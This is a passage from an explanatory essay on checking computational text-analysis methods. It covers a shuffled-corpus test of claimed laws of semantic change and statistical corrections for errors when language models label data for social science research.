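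The columns aren't comparable because people answered a different question in each. In the last column, GPT-5.5 agreed well with people about one model's topics, but for the other model the agreement disappeared in two of the three collections. Each correlation comes from only 20 topics, so the true figures could be quite different. Karakkaparambil James recommends reporting automated coherence, the language model's judgement and the amount of vocabulary change side by side instead of combining them into one score.

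### Words that seem to change their meaning

Manning had praised research that used word vectors to trace changes in meaning. The method relies on the idea that a word's neighbours reveal what it means. Researchers make a separate vector for a word in each decade, based on the words that appear near it, and measure how far the vector has moved. If x and y are the vectors from two decades, the usual measure is

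cosine distance = 1 − (x · y) / (|x| × |y|)

where x · y is the sum of the products of matching numbers and |x| is the vector's length. By 2016, researchers had used such distances to propose three general laws. The law of conformity held that common words change more slowly than rare ones. The law of innovation held that words with many meanings change faster. The law of prototypicality held that words typical of their category change more slowly, so "robin", a typical bird, should be more stable than "parrot".

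Dubossarsky, Grossman and Weinshall (2017) suspected in *Outta Control* that the method would find such patterns even if no word had changed, although Dubossarsky and Weinshall's field, and Dubossarsky's own law of prototypicality, depended on the method. They reasoned that a vector comes from a sample of text, and that chance affects small samples more.

Suppose two words each appear next to "bread" half the time and next to "wine" half the time, in every decade. The rare word occurs four times a decade. By luck, its counts might be 3 and 1 in one decade and 1 and 3 in the next, which gives a distance of

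1 − (3 × 1 + 1 × 3) / (√10 × √10) = 0.4

The common word occurs 400 times a decade. With equally ordinary chance variation, its counts would be 210 and 190 in one decade and 190 and 210 in a later one, a distance of only 0.005. Neither word's meaning has changed, but the rare word seems to have changed 80 times as much as the common one. Dubossarsky and colleagues proved that when vectors consist of raw counts like these, the expected distance falls as a word becomes more common.

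To find out how much this mattered in practice, they made a collection in which no word could have changed. They took five-word sequences from English fiction published between 1900 and 1999 and shuffled them among the decades, so that each "decade" contained text from the whole century. Any change they measured in the shuffled collection had to be noise. As expected, the average change was smaller there than in the real collection, and about the same from one decade to the next.

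But the supposed law of conformity looked just as strong. The correlation between a word's frequency and its measured change was −0.748 in the real collection and −0.747 in the shuffled one. Dubossarsky and colleagues then used statistical models to see how much of the variation in measured change each law could explain:

| Explanation | Real collection | Shuffled collection |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 67% | 56% |
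| Frequency and number of meanings | 68% | 60% |
| Frequency and typicality | 65% | 60% |

The last row uses a slightly different model, so it isn't directly comparable with the others. Without the shuffled collection, 67 percent would look like a major discovery about language, but the comparison shows that only a small part of the pattern can be put down to real change. None of the three laws survived in its strong form. Dubossarsky and colleagues conclude that frequency probably has a small effect, that typicality has a much weaker effect than they had thought, and that the number of meanings has no independent effect because it is so closely tied to frequency.

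They also traced the problem to the step in which researchers usually compress each word's vector to a few hundred numbers. They drew 30 random samples from books published in 1999, so that again no meaning could have changed. With raw counts, frequency and measured change had a correlation of −0.915. Giving more weight to informative neighbours weakened it to −0.295, but compression then brought it back to −0.793 because it distorts rare words more than common ones. When the vectors for the real and shuffled collections were left uncompressed, frequency explained much less of the variation, 8 percent in the real text and none in the shuffled text, which is the best evidence that some effect of frequency is real.

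Shuffling removes every difference between periods, so a pattern that disappears after shuffling is not necessarily a change in meaning. The ancient Greek word *mus* could mean "mouse", "mussel" or "muscle", and in medical writing it usually meant "muscle". If most of the surviving texts from one century are medical, the word will appear to change its meaning in that century even if Greek speakers used it as before. In 2019, Valerio Perrone and colleagues adapted a model of changing meanings to account for genre, and it became more accurate on Greek texts. Making a similar correction for another collection would require knowing what kinds of text have survived.

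### What these checks cost

Checks like these are rare and often slow, but some are cheap. Hoyle and colleagues paid people $2.50 or $3 for a survey that took eight or nine minutes and covered 40 topics. At those rates, having 15 people judge each of 150 topics would cost less than $200 per test, before the recruitment site's fees. None of the 40 papers they examined had done this, and price alone can't explain why.

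The more a test resembles real research, the more time and expertise it takes. Judging a list of words takes seconds, but the 2025 test by Hoyle and colleagues required people to read documents, and testing the climate tool required specialists who knew the negotiations, so these tests were small. They can still be worth doing, because a problem like the one with "express concern" may show up in a single interview, but they can't show that one tool is slightly better than another.

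Results are also hard to compare across projects. A scholar of medieval sermons can learn very little from the three climate experts' reactions about whether the same software would help with sermons. Each project has its own texts and its own definition of success, as projects in computational linguistics did before DARPA's contests. A shared test would make tools comparable, but might again reward exact matches that few historians need. Scholars can instead share procedures, such as the intruder test or sampling from the full range of scores, and publish their findings so that others can check them.

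The shuffled collection is the easiest of these checks to reuse. It needs no annotators, and anyone with dated texts can run it with some extra computing. It overturned a conclusion that more labelled examples would not have corrected, because the fault was in how the method measured change. It doesn't show what a word meant in 1920, though, so a historian who wants to know that still has to read the books.

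## Is an accurate classifier good enough to support a research finding?

Many social scientists now use a language model to label collections of posts too large to read, which can run to ten million, and then run their statistics on the labels. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 93 papers that test or give advice on this practice. Of these, 85 recommended it, but 48 of those 85 did not address validating the model. Papers that did validate mostly reported a simple score such as accuracy.

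Suppose a researcher wants to know which of two online groups is more hostile. Each group has 10,000 posts, of which 10 percent are hostile. The classifier finds 90 percent of the hostile posts in both groups, but it wrongly flags 5 percent of the harmless posts in group A and 15 percent in group B. Group B may consist of sports fans, who often talk about destroying each other when they only mean winning a game.

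| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts, flagged | 900 of 1,000 | 900 of 1,000 |
| Harmless posts, flagged | 450 of 9,000 | 1,350 of 9,000 |
| Accuracy | 94.5% | 85.5% |
| Measured share of hostile posts | 13.5% | 22.5% |

The classifier is 90 percent accurate overall, but the researcher would wrongly report that group B is far more hostile. A significance test wouldn't catch the mistake, because z would be about 17.

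### Correcting for known error rates

If the researcher knows how often the classifier errs in each group, the correction takes one line of algebra. Let p be the true share of hostile posts, s the share of hostile posts that the classifier flags, and f the share of harmless posts that it flags. The measured share m is then

m = s × p + f × (1 − p)

and solving for p gives

p = (m − f) / (s − f)

Group A: (0.135 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.10

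Group B: (0.225 − 0.15) / (0.90 − 0.15) = 0.10

The correction removes the false difference only because it uses each group's own error rates. Using the overall false-alarm rate of 10 percent for both groups would give 4.4 percent for A and 15.6 percent for B, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected figures.

If the error rates are the same in both groups, the formula gives a measured difference equal to the true difference multiplied by (s − f). For example, if s is 90 percent and f is 10 percent, a true difference of 10 points is measured as 8. Equal error rates therefore make real differences look smaller. Unequal error rates can also make a difference appear where there is none, hide a real one or reverse its direction.

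Corrections of this kind date back at least to a 1970 paper by Levy and Kass on screening for bacteria in urine. The error rates they use are also estimates. If experts checked 100 harmless posts from group B and happened to find 19 false alarms instead of 15, the corrected share for the group would be 4.9 percent instead of 10 percent. Error rates from another website or another year may be entirely wrong.

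### Similar accuracy, different findings

*Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) simulated a study of whether a new antibiotic causes more bad reactions than an older drug. Three imaginary annotators read the patients' records. The true effect was 1.0 on the scale of the analysis.

| Annotator's errors | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses more reactions to the new drug | 93.6% | 0.37 |
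| Misses more reactions to the old drug | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The least accurate annotator came closest to the truth about the drug's safety. The other two were nearly as accurate as each other but led to opposite mistakes about it.

Yang and Wang chose these errors to make their point, so they also reanalysed two published studies. One was an American trial of reading lessons with 5,494 young pupils, where human raters' scores of the children's essays gave an effect of 0.44. When eight language models scored the essays with the same rubric, every model's scores showed a significant benefit, but the estimates ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. The model whose scores correlated best with the human scores did not give the estimate closest to 0.44. The other study was of Russian state television. Some models' labels reproduced its finding that officials tend to get credit for good economic news, while others'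 suggested that officials tend to get blamed for bad news. The human labels may contain errors too, but the models' conflicting results for the same broadcasts can't all be right.

Researchers have long known about this problem, but communication scholars who used automated classifiers largely ignored it, according to a review in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (TeBlunthuis, 2023).

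### How often conclusions come out wrong

Baumann and colleagues measured the problem on a much larger scale. They had 18 language models label texts for 37 tasks from published social science, such as detecting a tweet's stance or a manifesto's ideology. Using several prompts for each task, they collected 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, for example that Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones, first with the human labels and again with each set of machine labels. They counted an error whenever the machine labels led to a different conclusion. They call such errors "LLM hacking", by analogy with p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a significant result.

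| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 1B | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds a difference where human labels show none | 26% | 26% | 8% |
| Misses a difference that human labels show | 32% | 59% | 93% |
| Finds a significant difference in the wrong direction | 4% | 16% | 4% |
| Overall risk | 31% | 50% | 53% |

The overall risk gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. GPT-4o had the lowest risk of the 18 models and Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, had the highest. A good score on the labelling task did not reliably prevent wrong conclusions. When the task was to label whether an essay mentions being a housewife, some combinations of model and prompt had an F1 of 93 percent and still led to the wrong conclusion half the time.

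The 31 percent figure treats a p-value of 0.049 from one set of labels and 0.051 from the other as opposite conclusions, though the evidence is practically the same. Errors were most common near the 0.05 threshold, but they were also frequent for clear-cut results, and Baumann and colleagues report that the figures changed little when they allowed for uncertainty in the human results. The models are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones probably make fewer labelling errors. But the gains from size had already slowed. Llama's risk fell by 14 points between its 1B and 8B versions and by only 5 more at 70B.

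A dishonest researcher could produce false findings much more often by choosing the model and prompt that give the desired result. For 94 percent of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one of the tested combinations of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. For 68 percent of those with a real difference, at least one combination reversed it. Readers can't detect this selection from a paper that reports a single model and prompt, so Baumann and colleagues want researchers to register those choices in advance and report every combination they try.

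### Adding a random sample of expert labels

Two related methods let researchers use machine labels without assuming the labels are accurate. In both, experts label a random sample of the texts, and the researchers use that sample to measure the machine's average error and subtract it from their estimate.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced one of them. For a simple share, the estimate is

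corrected share = machine's share in all texts − (machine's share in the sample − experts' share in the sample)

Suppose the classifier flags 22.5 percent of 10,000 posts from group B as hostile. Experts label another 400 posts, drawn at random from the same group, and find 40 hostile ones. The classifier flags 90 of those 400, so it overstates the share by 50/400, or 12.5 points. The corrected share is 22.5 − 12.5 = 10 percent. This correction doesn't require knowing s or f, or assuming anything about how the classifier works.

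The experts' sample alone would also have given 10 percent, so the machine labels are only useful if they make the estimate more precise. Halterman and Keith (2025), in *What is a protest anyway?*, set out the calculation. The 95 percent error bar extends on either side by

1.96 × √(variance of machine labels / N + variance of machine errors / n)

where N is the number of machine-labelled texts and n the number that experts labelled. Since N is large, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the second part, and it shrinks as the machine's errors become rarer. With the made-up figures for the two groups, the error bars are:

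| | Experts alone | Corrected machine labels | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | ±2.9 points | ±2.4 points | ±2.0 points |
| Group B | ±2.9 points | ±3.6 points | ±2.5 points |

In group B, the classifier makes so many errors that the corrected estimate is less precise than the experts' sample alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this problem with a number, λ (lambda), that controls how much weight the machine labels get:

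estimate = experts' share + λ × (machine's share in all texts − machine's share in the sample)

Setting λ to 0 gives the experts' estimate, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. A program picks the value that gives the narrowest error bar, which is about 0.63 for group A and 0.37 for group B. With these values, the machine labels narrow the error bar about as much as 460 extra expert labels would in group A and 155 would in group B.

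Social scientists usually want a regression, which might compare the groups while allowing for differences in their members' ages. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed design-based supervised learning for this purpose. It gives every text a corrected label:

corrected label = g + (R / π) × (Y − g)

Here Y is the experts' label, 1 for hostile and 0 for harmless, and g is a prediction of Y based on the machine label and anything else known about the text. R is 1 if experts labelled the text and 0 if they didn't, and π is the probability that they would be asked to label it. The researcher then runs the regression on the corrected labels.

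Some of these labels fall far outside the range from 0 to 1. Suppose 25 hostile posts each have a prediction of 0.3, and experts label 4 percent of all posts, so one of the 25 on average. The 24 unlabelled posts keep their 0.3. The labelled one gets 0.3 + 0.7/0.04 = 17.8, because its correction is scaled up to represent all 25. Together the labels add up to 24 × 0.3 + 17.8 = 25, so their average is 1, which is correct because every post is hostile. The average would still be 1 if the predictions were 0.6 or 0.1, which is why the method works however biased the machine is. The researcher trains the model behind g on other parts of the sample, so that no text's own expert label affects its prediction.

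### What the expert sample must look like

Egami and colleagues' guarantee requires that the texts sent to experts be chosen at random. The researcher must know each text's probability of selection, which must be above zero but can differ between texts. For example, a team could find more hostile posts for the same effort by sending experts a random 10 percent of the flagged posts and 2 percent of the rest, as long as it uses those figures for π. A sample of posts that someone happened to notice doesn't work, because nobody knows how likely each post was to be included.

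The sample also has to come from the collection under study. If experts label posts only from group A, researchers can't use those labels to estimate false alarms in group B. The whole collection must be available at the start, so the method doesn't cover posts that will appear next year. Halterman and Keith add that researchers can't use the same expert labels both to train the model and to correct it. The experts also shouldn't see the machine's labels, which could influence their own.

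*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for the number of expert labels needed to detect an effect of a given size. According to the paper, researchers will collect too few expert labels if they plan a study as if machine labels were just as good.

### How well the corrections work

In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, machine labels were 90 percent accurate, but 95 percent error bars that ignored the labeling mistakes contained the true value only 40 percent of the time. Correcting for the mistakes raised that to the proper 95 percent. They also tried the method on 18 real data sets. In one about misinformation, a language model was 78 percent accurate, and uncorrected error bars for the share of misinformation almost never contained the true figure. Error bars corrected with 100 expert labels contained it 96 percent of the time. The corrected estimate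 had a typical error of 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for an estimate from the 100 expert labels alone. On a data set about toxic language, where the model was only 57 percent accurate, the corrected estimate had a negligible advantage over the expert labels alone.

Baumann and colleagues compared 21 remedies and were less impressed. When they mixed expert and machine labels without correction, they found false differences 30 to 38 percent of the time, compared with about 10 percent when they used 100 expert labels alone. The best correction, a method related to design-based supervised learning that sends experts more of the texts the model probably got wrong, lowered the rate to the intended 5 percent. But the corrections missed many more real differences than the uncorrected mixtures did, by up to 60 percentage points. Part of that gap is misleading, because uncorrected labels produce so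 many significant results that some are bound to be right.

It is harder to explain why 1,000 expert labels alone, with an overall risk of about 20 percent, did better on average than any method that also used a language model. In theory, a well-tuned correction should do at least as well as the expert labels it is based on, but the theory holds for large samples and real ones can behave differently. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) found that both prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning usually beat the expert labels alone. On one misinformation data set, though, design-based supervised learning did worse than both prediction-powered inference and the expert labels alone, and the researchers couldn't find out why.

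Correcting for labeling errors loses less precision when the machine labels are better. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, show with three data sets that the choice of model can reverse the direction of a result. Correcting the results with design-based supervised learning made them valid again but less precise. Combining the labels of several open models before the correction recovered much of the lost precision.

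### Does the model apply the researcher's definition?

Social scientists write their definitions in a codebook, a manual that tells coders what counts as, say, a protest. A model given the codebook may still go by what "protest" usually means in the texts it trained on. *Codebook LLMs* (2024) raised and tested this concern. Accuracy can't show which meaning the model used, because the usual meaning and the researcher's definition agree on most texts.

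*Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models follow a codebook's definitions by shuffling those definitions among the labels. If the description of a rally now appears under the label "march", for example, a model that follows the codebook should label rallies as marches. On news reports of American protests, the small model Mistral 7B gave the label required by the shuffled codebook 11 percent of the time and the original label 56 percent of the time. Training the models on human-labelled texts improved their ordinary scores, but mostly made them more likely to keep giving the original labels when the definitions were shuffled.

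The shuffled codebook is an artificial test. A human coder might also take it for a printing error, and Mishra and colleagues tested only open models, most of them small. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) reports a less artificial experiment that gives better grounds for concern. It used a scheme for coding political events in which announcing a hunger strike counts as a threat, holding one as a protest, and ending one as yielding. Adding definitions, examples and rules for hard cases raised the average F1 of four small models from 0.46 to 0.63, but listing the same entries in reverse order changed 21 percent of the labels.

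Models can also be hard to correct. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, had nine models look for toxic messages. Adding definitions or examples fixed only 35 percent of the mistakes the models made without them. When the researchers supplied a definition from a different project, the models changed many of their labels but reported the same confidence as before. A researcher who pasted in the wrong definition therefore couldn't tell from the confidence scores.

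### Human coders also err and disagree

These findings count less heavily against machine labels because human coders don't follow codebooks reliably either. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, describe a codebook for deciding whether politicians are claiming credit or shifting blame. After several rounds of training, the original coders reached an agreement of 0.78, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Other coders, working only from the published codebook, reached about 0.43. The codebook evidently left out much of the definition the original coders used, and a language model has only the codebook to work from. Tai and Li used a model's errors to find unclear rules in two codebooks. After they rewrote those rules, the model made those errors less often on new texts.

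Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, make the strongest case for machine labels. They took one concept from each of 14 political science studies, labelled 100 texts for each concept without discussing them, and gave 13 language models the same instructions. On the seven concepts where the three researchers agreed best, their average agreement was 0.61, and every model but the oldest agreed with them at between 0.47 and 0.64. On the other seven, agreement among the researchers fell to 0.28, and the models' agreement with them fell to between 0.29 and 0.44. The models also disagreed with one another most on the texts that divided the humans. When the researchers clarified one vague codebook, agreement among the humans rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models improved too. Online crowd workers did worse than the models.

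So a researcher who would have hired crowd workers loses little by using a good model, and a disagreement with one human coder is weak evidence that the model is wrong. But the three coders were doctoral students without training in these codebooks, and the paper acknowledges that a trained team would probably agree more often. Equal agreement also doesn't make machine labels safe for comparing groups. The classifier in the hostility example is right 90 percent of the time, more often than many human coders, but most of its errors are still in group B. Human errors can also be uneven across groups, so hand-labelled studies need the same check.

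For texts with no clear answer, Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range. If 800 of 10,000 posts are clearly hostile and another 500 could be read either way, the hostile share is between 8 and 13 percent. When the experts mislabel texts through carelessness, *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) adds a second correction, based on a random sample of their labels that adjudicators review.

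### The experts' categories

All these corrections move the result towards what the experts would have found if they had labelled everything. They don't show that the experts' category is valid for the question. Suppose the experts catch every hostile post but also count 8 percent of group B's harmless banter as hostile. A perfect correction would give 10 percent for group A and 17.2 percent for group B, so the false difference between the groups would return.

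Expert labels can bias an estimate even when the experts follow their instructions exactly. Halterman and Keith compared four real codebooks for protests and found that they disagree about riots, labour strikes and whether one person can hold a protest. They then simulated a study of how protests affect votes against the government, in which peaceful protests increased those votes slightly and violent ones reduced them sharply. The simulated researcher wanted to measure the effect of peaceful protests, and used design-based supervised learning to correct 10,000 machine labels with 1,000 expert labels. The corrected estimate was right on average when the codebook excluded violence by protesters. When the codebook didn't mention violence, the experts' labels mixed peaceful and violent protests, and the corrected estimate was wrong. Making the machine more accurate narrowed the range of estimates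 but didn't bring them closer to the true effect.
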